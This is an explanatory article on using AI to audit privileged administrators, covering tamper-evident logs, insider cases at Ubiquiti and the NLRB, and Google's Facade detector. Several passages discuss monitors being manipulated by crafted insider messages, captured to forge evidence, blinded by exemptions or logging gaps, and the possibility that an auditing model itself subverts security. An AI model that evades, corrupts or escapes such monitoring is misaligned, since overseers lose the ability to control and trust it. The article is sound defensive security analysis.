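# AI auditing of human administrators and control of the auditing model

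## Privileged administrators and the proposal to audit them with AI

AI auditing of human administrators is a security measure in which an AI system reads records of what the holders of an organisation's most powerful accounts do on its computers, and flags actions for a person to investigate. It particularly interests companies that build large AI models, where a few staff can reach files that a rival firm or a foreign intelligence service would want. Parts of it exist, but the full version, in which an AI reviews every privileged action, is still a plan.

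A privileged administrator is a person whose account can change permissions, logs or systems that ordinary staff cannot. Any sizeable organisation has a few, since somebody must create accounts, repair servers and restore backups. In an AI company, these accounts can also give access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. An administrator with the right access could copy the weights out, give another account permission to do so, or tamper with a training run. Some administrators could also delete the log entries that would show these actions, which is a particular problem because most other safeguards depend on accurate logs.

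Companies already restrict these accounts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its controls in its February 2026 Risk Report. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights, privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour, and a central system collects logs and looks for anomalies. But Anthropic also said its protections were not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. Because this definition is based on access rather than skill, it covers any administrator of those systems.

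A rule that requires a second person's approval fails when no second person is available. Organisations therefore keep break-glass access, which is emergency access that skips the usual approval and that someone should review afterwards. For example, an on-call engineer who finds at three in the morning that the approval service has crashed can use the emergency account to repair it, then write a note about the repair. A dishonest administrator could wait for a real outage and use it as cover for theft. Because break-glass access relies on later review instead of prevention, its safety depends on whether the review happens and what the reviewer can see.

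Someone who reviews administrators' work needs broad access. An engineer's note contains only what the engineer chose to write, so to check it the reviewer must read the original log, look up who changed which permission, and often open the system in question. To stop an abuse under way, the reviewer must also be able to lock the account. This access makes the reviewer a privileged administrator too. Read-only rights help, but a person who can read everything the administrators touch is still a target for bribery.

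### The chain of auditors

A laboratory might have 40 privileged administrators who each make 200 logged actions a day, or 8,000 in all. One of them maintains the logging system and can change its settings, including which events it records. At one minute per action, reviewing a day's logs takes about 133 hours, or a day's work for 17 people. These reviewers need access comparable to that of the administrators, so 57 people could now misuse such access instead of 40. Having a second team check the first team's 8,000 verdicts at the same speed would require 17 more people. If the laboratory can't afford this many reviewers, it can check a sample. One person can read 5 percent of the actions in a working day, but a single bad action then has a 19 in 20 chance of going unread.

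This regress, in which each person who checks others must be checked by someone else, is the chain of auditors. Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, took it from the Roman poet Juvenal, who held that a husband gains nothing by putting his wife under guard, because he cannot trust the guards either. If the guards need guards, those guards need guards too, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Hurwicz added that letting each guard watch several people does not solve the problem, because the capacity for guarding may run out.

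Hurwicz did not think the problem was hopeless, since rules are mostly enforced in ordinary life, and he described several ways the regress can stop. A physical device can enforce a rule, such as spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some people with influence enforce rules because they believe in them; Hurwicz called these people intervenors and thought them rare but real. Voters can remove an official who tolerates corrupt subordinates. Three guards can stand in a circle, each watching the next. Ambition can also motivate enforcement as well as honesty can. In one of his cases, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials who wanted to advance their careers set up a sting operation and had them arrested.

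For Hurwicz, enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, given everything that people can really do, including illegal moves. This standard is easier to meet than it first looks, because it requires cheating to be unattractive at each link in the chain but does not require an incorruptible guard at the top. Hurwicz said that the circle of guards works if watching produces honest behaviour, but he did not consider what happens when the three guards collude, which is a large omission for a group of forty administrators who share an office.

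### The proposal

In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued that AI makes practical some security policies that fail with human staff, either because they take too much labour or because the people doing the monitoring would themselves need monitoring. In his scheme, each command an administrator wants to run goes first to an AI, along with its context. If the AI judges the command very suspicious, it blocks it and alerts another employee. If the command looks only somewhat suspicious, the AI lets it run and marks it for later review without telling the user. This resembles the rule that a second employee must approve, except that the AI checks every action instead of a few.

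The post's bolder idea, which Shlegeris called trust displacement, is to have an AI do administrators' tasks and take away the dangerous powers that people need to do them. Administrators would ask for what they want in plain English, and the AI would write the commands. This has an advantage over monitoring because a clever insider might write a command whose harm the monitoring AI fails to notice, and the same harm should be harder to hide in an English request. Shlegeris also expected AI to write the very detailed permission rules that people find too tedious to write, and to investigate automatic alarms that nobody has time for. He was "very unsure" whether all this would radically reduce risk.

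He stated openly that the scheme assumes the AI is not itself trying to subvert the security measures. He called such models "trusted" and said only that other models would require further measures, mostly sting operations. One commenter challenged this assumption, suspecting that the proposal needed a "Goldilocks" system, clever enough to spot suspicious actions but not so clever that using it widely inside the company would be dangerous. Another replied that GPT-4, the leading model of the year before, was already of some use for the job. If so, a modest model might be both safe and good enough. Models have since become far more capable, so they are better able to spot suspicious actions, but this does little to resolve the concern about using them widely inside the company.

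A longer comment challenged the word "trusted" on different grounds. A model may start out well-behaved and still be manipulated by the first cunning message an insider sends it, and insiders are the people most likely to know which messages work. Shlegeris had partly anticipated this. He argued that an insider cannot practise, because someone who loses his job after the first failed attempt has no chance to make a hundred. He also suggested keeping text the suspect wrote away from the model wherever the task allows it. Both answers are reasonable, but they assume that the insider has no private copy of the auditor to practise on.

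In 2024 Shlegeris wrote that AI companies were not planning measures of this kind, but at least one now is. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, includes one called "eyes on everything". By 1 January 2027 the company aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities, and to use AI to analyse them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Anthropic warns that its roadmaps may change. The version of 19 October 2026 still lists the goal as current, with the same wording and target date as the 5 May version, and Anthropic has not reported it as met, altered or dropped in any of the twelve dated updates.

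Anthropic has taken partial steps. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, made unexpected behaviour on its machines easier to see, and extended after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier AI agents. That monitoring covers what the agents do, and the post does not claim that an AI reviews the commands administrators type themselves.

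### Whether AI ends the chain or moves the trust

Some people hope an AI could be the last auditor because there are too few human auditors to read everything, and those auditors work alongside the people they check. An auditing model, the AI system that reads the records and decides which to flag, could check all 8,000 of the laboratory's actions every day, and it has no colleagues to protect. *AI auditing AI*, by Alan Shark, who writes on technology in government, lists scale, speed and consistency among the attractions, but it discusses AI that checks other AI systems, not staff.

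A less obvious advantage of an AI auditor is that its owner can copy it and test the copy. A company can't put a human security officer through a thousand staged thefts and then send him to work with no memory of them. Anthropic has done something like this with the AI supervisor that monitors its coding agents. In the February report, Anthropic said the supervisor's recall, the share of real misuse that it flags, was 91 percent on 187 subtle synthetic attacks. The culprits in these attacks were AI agents, and the test covered the supervisor alone, without the filter that later discards many of its flags. The supervisor also didn't check everything at that time. For over 90 percent of employees, it ran on at least a tenth of code edits and commands. Still, no company could produce even that much evidence about a human review team. If the copy does well in tests, and the deployed model is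 the one the company tested, the need for another auditor to check it looks much weaker.

But people still run the auditing model. A controller is anyone who can configure, train, update or switch off the model. Controllers choose its settings, which are the instructions, thresholds, exemptions and alert routes it works under. To be safe from the 17 human reviewers, a thief would have had to corrupt several of them or be lucky. With one model, he needs only one exemption, which is a rule or learned behaviour that stops the model from flagging a certain person or kind of action. The model would still review all the other records as before. A language model on a company server also lacks two advantages of Hurwicz's tyre spikes: a driver cannot persuade the spikes to let him pass, and anyone can see whether they are still in the road.

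A recent lapse at Anthropic shows how long a gap in coverage can last. The company runs classifiers, small models that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced the 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's disclosure, notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The classifiers were filtering conversations, not auditing administrators, and neither account suggests that the gap was deliberate. But even a very good classifier cannot catch anything in traffic that never reaches it, and it is hard to see why a deliberate gap of the same kind would have been found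 sooner.

The people who control an audit also decide when it is no longer needed. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and altered roadmap items, records that the company reviewed samples of its training data, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the review routinely. That may well have been a sensible use of effort. But finding nothing can mean either that there is nothing to find or that the auditor cannot find it, and the people who ran the review decided which explanation to believe.

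The long comment on Shlegeris's post warned of more than missed thefts. An attacker who captured the auditing system could have it destroy or forge evidence, and the first employee to notice something odd might be accused of leaking secrets, with forged documents as proof. Shark names the problem of infinite regress and answers that humans must remain in the loop at some point, which leaves Juvenal's question of who watches those humans. Two other items in Anthropic's roadmap are relevant to whoever controls the auditing model: a prototype for what it calls inference verification, which checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights, and a commitment to embed independent evaluators inside the company.

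### From record to response

How well either case holds up depends on details, which are easiest to find by following one action through the system. The action first appears as an access record, a log entry that shows who did what to which resource and when. Good records are hard to keep. A commenter on Shlegeris's post pointed out that many organisations do not log the lookups their computers use to find network addresses, because there are too many, and that a user who knows one command line is monitored can use another.

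The auditing model then reads the record. It may be a statistical model that scores how unusual an access is, like Google's Facade, or a language model that can also read the stated reason for the access. If the score or judgement passes a threshold, the system raises an alert. The false positive rate, the share of harmless events that the model flags, matters here as much as recall. At a rate of 1 percent, the laboratory would get about 80 false alerts a day.

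People still have to review those alerts. In February 2026, Anthropic's supervisor of coding agents produced about 10,000 positives a week. A second model removed common kinds of false positive, a tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic admitted in its August post that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer than they should have been.

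The controls are the powers to change the records, the model, the alerts or the human response. Some uses of those powers are innocent. A small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of the coding supervisor, for instance because they worked with user data that needed privacy protections the monitor could not yet provide. In the imagined laboratory, the administrator who can edit log settings has no access to the auditing model and may never want it. He turns off the logging of one kind of file copy for ten minutes. The model correctly judges every record it receives that day and raises no alert.

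## The access records and who can alter them

An auditing model can judge only the records it receives, and several people can interfere with a record before it arrives. The administrator who turned off logging for ten minutes prevented records from being created, but he could instead have interfered with them at a later stage.

### From the server to the model

When an engineer copies a file of model weights from a storage server, software on the server writes an access record. The server's administrator chooses which kinds of events the software records, and can also change the clock or stop the software. Interference does the most damage before a record is written, because a record that never existed leaves nothing for anyone to find later.

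A small program called a forwarder then sends the record over the network to a central store, usually in batches. While the record waits on the server, the server's administrator can edit or delete it, and a network administrator can block or delay it. Copying a file can take minutes, so a model that receives the record six hours later can help investigate the copying but can't help stop it.

The people who run the central store can edit and delete records, decide who sees them, and set the retention period, after which the store deletes records automatically. Shortening that period destroys evidence but looks like routine maintenance. A filter selects which records go to the auditing model. Someone who edits the filter can keep all of a server's records from the model without changing them in the store.

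In a cloud system, one account can control nearly every step, so a thief may not need the accomplices he would need if a different person controlled each one. Daniel Berulis, a cloud engineer at the US National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), described the highest kind of account on the agency's Microsoft cloud in a sworn declaration, which lawyers sent to Congress as part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). He said its holder can restrict who sees the logs, delay their retention, send them elsewhere and, in some applications, remove them. He compared an ordinary top administrator to the head of a company that rents part of a building, and the holder of this account to the building's owner, who has the sign-in book and the security cameras. He added that Microsoft advises against giving auditors such accounts. Auditors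 can use read-only roles instead.

### The theft at Ubiquiti

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, a maker of wireless networking equipment, and had administrative access to its cloud servers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*), he used that access in December 2020 to download gigabytes of confidential data. He altered the log retention policies to hide this, and changed other files to make colleagues look responsible. The prosecutors call the firm only "Company-1", but Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) identifies it as Ubiquiti.

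In January 2021, while working on the team repairing the damage, Sharp sent his employer, Ubiquiti, an anonymous ransom note asking for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. The company refused, and he published some of the files. After the FBI searched his home that March, he posed as a whistleblower and spread a false story that an unknown intruder had taken over the company's cloud accounts. The share price fell by about 20 percent in two days. He pleaded guilty in 2023. The judge rejected his claim that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill" and sentenced him to six years in prison.

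If the prosecutors' account is right, the company should have kept a copy of the logs, with its own retention period, that Sharp's administrative rights did not cover. It should also have kept anyone who held those rights during the theft off the response team until someone else had checked their activity. An auditing model would have done little about either problem. It might have flagged the downloads if it had received the records in time, and a sudden change to log retention should look suspicious to any competent reviewer. But Sharp could have read the alert if it had gone to the response team.

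The U.S. Department of Justice reported that Sharp's home internet address became visible during the theft, after an outage at his house. This suggests some record of his connections survived his changes, though he exposed the address by accident.

### Chaining the records together

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change an old record without creating a mismatch that someone else can find. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length, commonly 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string, so the string can be used to identify the input.

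In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new record and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)

The two bars mean that the computer joins the two pieces end to end before hashing them. The first link uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. If somebody edits record 3,000 after the laboratory has chained its 8,000 records for the day, the recomputed h_3000 will differ from the original. So will every later hash through h_8000, because each is computed from the one before it. Anyone who noted the original h_8000 can detect the change by recomputing the chain from the stored records and comparing the final hash.

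But an administrator who can edit record 3,000 can usually also recompute the 5,001 hashes from that record to the end, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. The altered chain is then internally consistent, and an auditor can detect the edit only by comparing the new h_8000 with an earlier copy stored where the administrator cannot reach it.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, made this kind of rewriting harder by adding a secret key that changes with every record. The logging machine shares the first key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key to stamp each link of the chain, replaces the key with its own hash, and erases the old one:

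stamp_i = MAC(key_i, h_i), then key_(i+1) = H(key_i)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a stamp that only someone with the key can produce. Because nobody can run a hash backwards, an intruder who seizes the machine after record 3,000 gets key 3,001 but none of the earlier ones, and cannot forge earlier stamps. The trusted machine can derive every key from the first and check every stamp. The intruder can still delete records, but the trusted machine will notice at the next contact. The intruder also can't make the log look as if it ended early, because a properly finished log has a closing entry, and the machine erases the last key after writing that entry.

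The same design lets a reader see some records without being able to change any. Each record has its own encryption key, and the trusted machine can release only the keys for certain types of record. An auditing model could have this kind of access.

The scheme protects records that a machine wrote before it was compromised. That suits a break-in from outside, but the laboratory's log administrator was there when the log started and could have kept a copy of the first key. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) fits his case better because it assumes that the log's operator is untrustworthy from the first day. In their design, outside auditors keep the operator honest by repeatedly demanding proofs.

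### Merkle trees and short proofs

Those proofs are long with a simple chain. To show that one record belongs to a chain with a known end, the operator must supply material for every later link. Crosby and Wallach calculated that this averages 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes, in a log of 80 million events. Their tree-shaped log needed about 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

The structure is a Merkle tree, almost the same as the one used in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates by which browsers recognise genuine websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines how that tree is built. The log hashes each record to make a leaf, hashes neighbouring leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, changes if any record changes.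 The log adds one prefix before hashing a record and a different prefix before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

Take four records whose leaf hashes are a, b, c and d. The log hashes a with b to get g, and c with d to get h. Hashing g with h gives the root, k. Someone who has the fourth record and k can check whether the record is in the log with two more hashes, c and g, which form an inclusion proof. He hashes the record to get d, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h, and compares the result with k. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The laboratory's 8,000 records are fewer than 2^13, or 8,192, so a proof for any of them needs at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. In a log of a full year's records, nearly three million, a proof would need at most 22 hashes.

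A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains the whole of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose k is the root of the first four records, and three more arrive whose own tree has the root l. The new root is the hash of k and l together, so a person who kept k from the day before needs only l to check it. If k and l produce the new root, nobody has changed the first four records. The proof is longer when the old log does not exactly fill one side of the tree, but for the 16,000 records of the laboratory's first two days it needs at most 15 hashes.

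An investigator can use an inclusion proof months later to check that the record she sees is the one the log originally held. A program beside the auditing model could run the same check on everything the model reads, which would expose any record altered after the root covering it was sent out. Consistency proofs are useful to outsiders because checking them requires only hashes, not the records. A company would be reluctant to share its access records, since they can reveal what it is working on and who has access to that work.

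### Keeping the root out of reach

None of this helps if the same administrator holds both the records and the only copy of the root. He can edit a record, rebuild the tree and replace the old root, and every later proof will succeed. Someone else must therefore hold a copy of the root before he makes the change.

This changes who can serve in the chain of auditors. Human reviewers of the laboratory's records needed powers close to those of the administrators they checked. Someone who holds a root only has to keep 32 bytes and compare them, which requires no account on the company's systems and no sensitive data. An outside evaluator or a rival company could do it, and Crosby and Wallach mention printing the value in a newspaper. A holder can still take a bribe to swap the root, which is a reason to have several. Crosby and Wallach's design still assumes that at least one auditor is incorruptible,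 but a company can enlist many more people to hold roots than it would ever allow to read its logs.

The holders also have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and give each holder a root that matches the version he wants that person to see. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log operator can do this in Certificate Transparency. Users could detect it by comparing what they received, but the standard leaves the method to other work. Until that work is done, they write, each log has to count as a trusted third party. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines could also record each other's latest chain values in their own logs, so that rewriting one log convincingly would mean rewriting the others.

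The timing of each copy also matters. If the laboratory sends out its root at midnight, an administrator has until then to rewrite the morning's records. Certificate Transparency has a similar gap, because a log may take up to a fixed maximum time to add a certificate it has accepted, and may show users a root that is equally old. A bad certificate can therefore be in use for up to twice that limit before it is available for audit. Schneier and Kelsey say the designer can shorten the interval as the danger grows, and that a machine with a fast, reliable connection should send every record straight to the trusted machine. That seems the right choice for an AI company, whose servers are online all day, provided the servers' administrators have no rights over the trusted machine.

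Detecting a deletion does not restore the record, and Schneier and Kelsey note that only physical means, such as write-once disks or a paper printout, can prevent deletion. Companies also have good reasons to delete old logs, including privacy rules and storage costs. Crosby and Wallach's tree can allow for this by marking records, for example as "important", when they enter the log. Each branch of the tree carries the mark if anything below it does, so the operator can remove unmarked branches and prove that no marked record was removed with them. If Ubiquiti had kept such a log with outside auditors, Sharp could still have shortened the retention period, but the next request for a proof would have failed.

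Similar fingerprints can fix the auditing model's weights and settings, though proving that the model actually ran with them takes more machinery.

### Events that nobody recorded

These methods can show that someone changed or removed an existing record, but they can't show that an unrecorded event took place, even if every record in the log is intact. Crosby and Wallach count unlogged activity by insiders as part of the threat, but their guarantee covers an event only after a client has logged it correctly. Schneier and Kelsey add that an attacker who controls a machine can make it log anything, and that a careful attacker might even log a fake attack hours after the real one.

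Certificate Transparency is intended to lead browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that lacks proof of submission to a log, which would make a secret certificate useless to whoever obtained it. A store of model weights could follow the same rule and release a file only after the log had returned a signed receipt for the request, so that the request was recorded before the file was released. The weak points are the people who maintain the store, since they could remove the rule, and break-glass access, since an engineer cannot get a receipt from a log that has crashed. Browsers enforce the rule on computers that the issuer of a certificate does not control, but a company that runs both the store and the log has no such separation unless it creates one.

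Other remedies check for missing records. Each server can number its records, so that if 4,117 arrives straight after 4,115, the gap shows that one is missing. Each server can also send a short record every minute even when nothing happens, and a separate program can raise an alarm if that record fails to arrive. Both methods use few resources and can detect crashes as well as deliberate tampering. Neither would catch the laboratory's administrator, because he turned off only one kind of event and the server went on numbering and sending all the others without a break.

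Recording independently at both ends of a connection is more likely to expose an unlogged copy. If the storage server logs what it sends and the network gateway separately counts what leaves the building, a copy missing from the server's log still adds to the gateway's count. To hide it, the administrator would need control of both. In practice, clocks differ and compression changes file sizes, so somebody has to sort through harmless mismatches. A simpler measure, which would also have caught him, is for the logging system to record every change to its own settings and immediately send each record to a store he does not run.

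### The allegation at the National Labor Relations Board

Berulis's declaration concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House initiative that placed staff in federal agencies to cut costs and modernise their technology. He said that on 3 March 2025 a senior IT manager passed on an instruction to give DOGE staff the highest level of account and to keep "no logs or records" of the accounts the agency set up for them. Krebs on Security (2025) described this as a demand for accounts exempt from network logging, which would conceal what the accounts did, but the declaration's wording may refer only to records of their creation. Either omission would leave an auditor with little evidence.

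The agency already had a control for such accounts. Berulis said that he and his colleagues had to request privileged access, give a reason and get approval, and that the access was temporary, lasting at most an hour for the highest role he could hold. If his allegation is true, the agency lacked a record of each new account that no manager could waive and that the account itself could not reach.

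He also described signs of a gap in the logs. Records about newly created network resources were missing, and a monitoring tool was off. The cloud bill had risen by 8 percent in a month with no new resources to explain it, and outgoing traffic had jumped without a matching rise in incoming traffic. He estimated that about 10 gigabytes had left the case management system. The bill and the traffic figures, as a second source of records, gave him reason to suspect that something had happened, but they could not show which files had left or who had taken them. No major alert had gone off, and he said the agency lacked advanced tools for detecting internal threats at the time.

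NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reported that 11 technical experts had reviewed Berulis's account and that internal documents supported it. Tim Bearese, a spokesman for the NLRB, rejected the account, telling NPR that the agency had not given DOGE access to its systems and that DOGE had not asked for it. He said the agency had investigated Berulis's concerns and "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred".

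GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025 by the two DOGE staff assigned to the NLRB. NLRB officials told GAO that DOGE had first contacted them on 15 April, the day after Berulis's disclosure. GAO did not examine earlier dates, including those in March, because the agency's Inspector General was investigating them. It also could not verify what level of access the two had received, because the NLRB had deleted their accounts on individual systems before GAO asked to see them. GAO relied instead on sign-in logs for their main network accounts, which still existed.

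The Inspector General's investigation was still open in July 2026, according to beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), which summarises a Wired report. If someone outside the agency had received a root of its logs every day that March, investigators could now check whether anyone had since removed records from that month. They would still need another source to find out whether any accounts were never recorded.

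## Scoring unusual access with a statistical model

Even complete access records are of little use until something picks out the few that a person should look at. Since 2018 Google has used a statistical model called Facade to do this for its own staff. Facade scores each access by how unlikely it is, given whom the person works with and who usually opens the file, and analysts investigate the highest scores. It does not consider any reason the person gave, because judging reasons takes a language model. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in unusual detail and reports that in its first weeks the system uncovered several serious malicious events that nobody at Google had suspected.

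Google also runs fixed rules, but they catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated. A classifier trained on past thefts has a similar weakness, because there are few past thefts and the next thief will probably want something else. Counting downloads can catch someone who takes ten thousand documents but not someone who opens a single valuable chip design, so Google wanted a model that could score each access individually.

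### How Facade describes people and files

In Facade, every event pairs a person with a resource, which can be a document, a database table or an internal web service. Facade describes the person by job category, rough length of employment and four lists of colleagues, without using their name. Two of the lists cover people who attend the same meetings, with more weight for small meetings, and people who review each other's code. The other two cover staff who share a manager (or, at half weight, a manager's manager) and staff in the same cost centre. Google updates these descriptions daily, so the model doesn't need retraining when someone changes teams.

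Facade represents the resource more simply, as a list of the people who have used it before, weighted by how often they used it. A payroll spreadsheet, for example, is represented by the payroll staff who open it. This works for files created after Google trained the model, and nobody has to feed confidential documents into a security tool. But the representation also omits what the person did with the resource, so viewing a folder and sharing it with another account produce the same input. For an administrator, the action can matter more than which folder it was.

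A neural network then turns the person's description into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. A separate network for each kind of resource does the same for the resource. Training makes the arrows for people and the resources they normally use point in similar directions. The score is the cosine distance between the two arrows. For arrows of length one, this means multiplying matching numbers, adding the products and subtracting the total from one. The arrows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) point in nearly the same direction and give 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, so the access is unremarkable. The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and give 1, which is the highest possible score because Facade's vectors contain no negative numbers.

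### Training without any thefts

Google has very few known insider thefts to learn from, so it trains Facade without them. It assumes that almost all past accesses were innocent, and it creates artificial suspicious ones by matching employees with resources that other people opened. If Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a server log, the artificial accesses are Alice opening the log and Bob opening the budget. Training lowers the scores of real accesses and raises the scores of artificial ones, using ten artificial accesses for every real one.

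Some of the fake events are plausible. Alice and Bob, for example, may be on the same team and open each other's files every week. These fakes do little harm, because such pairs also appear among the real events, which lower their scores again.

A worse problem is that the model could do the task just by matching identities, because only real pairs have both halves from the same person. This could happen if the data identified the person in both halves, for example through a login cookie. The model would then give every real access, including thefts, a score of zero. Timestamps can cause the same failure. Google therefore keeps such clues out of the inputs and tests candidate models on events involving people or files that it held back from training.

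### Why the scores rank events by lift

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that this training, if it works perfectly, ranks events by a quantity that statisticians call lift:

lift = P(a,c) / (P(a)P(c))

Here a is the action of opening a particular resource, and c is the context, the kind of person who opened it. P(a,c) is the share of all events that combine the two, P(a) is the share that involve the resource, and P(c) is the share that come from that kind of person. If people opened resources at random, the lift would be 1 everywhere. A lift above 1 means the pairing happens more often than it would by chance. The events with the lowest lift get the highest scores.

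Suppose a company logs 1,000 events, 200 from storage engineers and 100 from recruiters. Fifty of the events record someone opening the model weights, and that person is a storage engineer in 40 of them and a recruiter in one. Two other events record recruiters opening an archive of old job interviews.

| Event | Actual share, P(a,c) | Share expected by chance, P(a)P(c) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
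| Storage engineer opens the weights | 0.040 | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 | 4 |
| Recruiter opens the weights | 0.001 | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Recruiter opens the interview archive | 0.002 | 0.002 × 0.10 = 0.0002 | 10 |

Lift ranks the recruiter's access to the weights as the most suspicious of the three. It ranks the archive as the least suspicious, because the people who opened it are the ones who would be expected to. A detector that flagged rare events would flag the archive, since staff opened it only twice.

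Shuffling produces this ranking because it pairs people with resources at random without changing how often each appears. If the company shuffled its 1,000 events once, about 5 of the fake events would pair a recruiter with the weights, compared with 1 real event. About 10 fake events would pair a storage engineer with the weights, compared with 40 real ones. Training pushes the scores of these two pairings in opposite directions because the recruiter pairing is mostly fake and the storage engineer pairing is mostly real.

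The proof turns this into a small minimisation problem. Let s be the score of one pairing, and let ℓ be a penalty that shrinks as its input grows, so that a real event costs ℓ(−s) and a fake costs ℓ(s). With α as the weight given to fakes, the expected cost of the pairing is:

P(a,c) ℓ(−s) + α P(a)P(c) ℓ(s)

At the best value of s the slope is zero, which gives:

α ℓ′(s) / ℓ′(−s) = P(a,c) / (P(a)P(c))

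The right-hand side is the lift. The left-hand side falls as s rises, so a pairing with a higher lift must have a lower score. With a common choice of penalty, ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)), and α = 1, the best score is exactly −ln(lift), which is −1.4 for the storage engineer, 1.6 for the recruiter at the weights and −2.3 for the recruiter at the archive.

The proof assumes that each pairing's score can be adjusted independently and that training uses the true probabilities. In practice, Facade has to estimate most pairings' scores from similar pairings, and it uses a more complicated penalty that compares the scores of real events with those of fake ones. Training is therefore meant to make the scores approximate lift, but how closely they do has to be tested.

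### Grouping one person's events

Before an analyst sees anything, Facade discards events that similar people have in common, even if they scored high. If two people with similar colleagues open similar resources at about the same time, they probably have a shared reason. Google considers the filter safe because corrupting several people should be much harder than corrupting one. Requiring a second employee's approval rests on the same assumption. Like Hurwicz's circle of guards, the filter fails if colleagues collude. In the version Google tuned, one matching colleague was enough for Facade to discard an event.

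Facade then clusters each person's similar actions and adds up the highest score from each cluster. Say an engineer loads an unfamiliar dashboard, which sends 300 web requests that each score 0.6. She also opens two related documents that score 0.8 and 0.7, and a database table that scores 0.9. Her total is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.3. A colleague who only loaded the dashboard gets 0.6. If Facade added up every event instead, they would get 182.4 and 180, and the dashboard's many requests would make them look almost equally suspicious.

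Averaging the scores would be worse, because anyone could lower their average by doing plenty of ordinary work. Google wanted a total that harmless activity can never reduce. It acknowledges that clustering does not quite guarantee this, but found that it works well in practice.

### The test with 15 volunteers

Google tested Facade on 15 full-time employees with an interest in security, most of them software engineers. For two weeks, under supervision, they used their ordinary accounts to look for sensitive information outside their normal area of work. They chose their own methods and could cooperate, but were not allowed to take any data out. The four target areas were a media-sharing platform, an unreleased hardware product, security research, and AI research, which included unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Investigators later matched 980 events in the logs to these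 staged attacks, 325 of them aimed at AI research. Facade had to find them among roughly 10 billion events a year, or 27 million a day.

| What analysts audit | Daily workload | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| The top 1 in 100,000 events | About 270 events | 4 of the 980 attack events |
| The top 1 in 10,000 events | About 2,700 events | Almost 10 percent of the hardware attack events, and at least one event in three of the four target areas |
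| The 10 highest-ranked people each day | 10 people | 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers |

Because attacks are so rare, nearly everything analysts audit is harmless, and the share of events they audit is almost the same as the false positive rate. In the first row that rate is an excellent 0.001 percent, but recall is only 0.4 percent. Google's best-known figure, a false positive rate of 0.0003 percent, is the rate at which the highest-ranked attack event appears. Its other headline figure, below 0.01 percent, counts people rather than events, and is based on ten audits a day in a workforce of more than 100,000. At that rate, recall was between 20 and 27 percent of attackers.

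Ranking people is the better use of analysts' time. Simpler ways of combining scores, such as taking a person's average or highest score, needed far more audits for a similar result. Waiting a week before auditing the same person again also helped, because otherwise the same names kept returning to the top. Removing shared events cut the false positive rate at the low end by a factor of more than 20 for web requests, but made no noticeable difference for documents.

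Kantchelian and colleagues defend the low recall on single events by saying that one caught event leads to an investigation, which can find the rest. Many of the other attack events were innocuous on their own, such as looking someone up in the staff directory. This defence is fair when the attacker spends two weeks browsing, but less reassuring when the attacker is an administrator who already knows where the weights are and needs to copy them only once.

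Google was evaluating its own system, on logs it cannot share, and it assumed that analysts recognise every attack they audit, though real analysts will miss some. The volunteers were also told to go outside their normal work, which is the behaviour that Facade detects, so the result is weak evidence about thieves who stay inside theirs. The sample of 15 is also small, and catching 3 or 4 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 50 percent. A further worry for AI research is that 260 of the 325 events were web or service requests, the type on which Facade did worst. However, a model trained on data that ended a year before the attacks performed about as well at the lowest false positive rates, which is impressive given how often Google reorganises.

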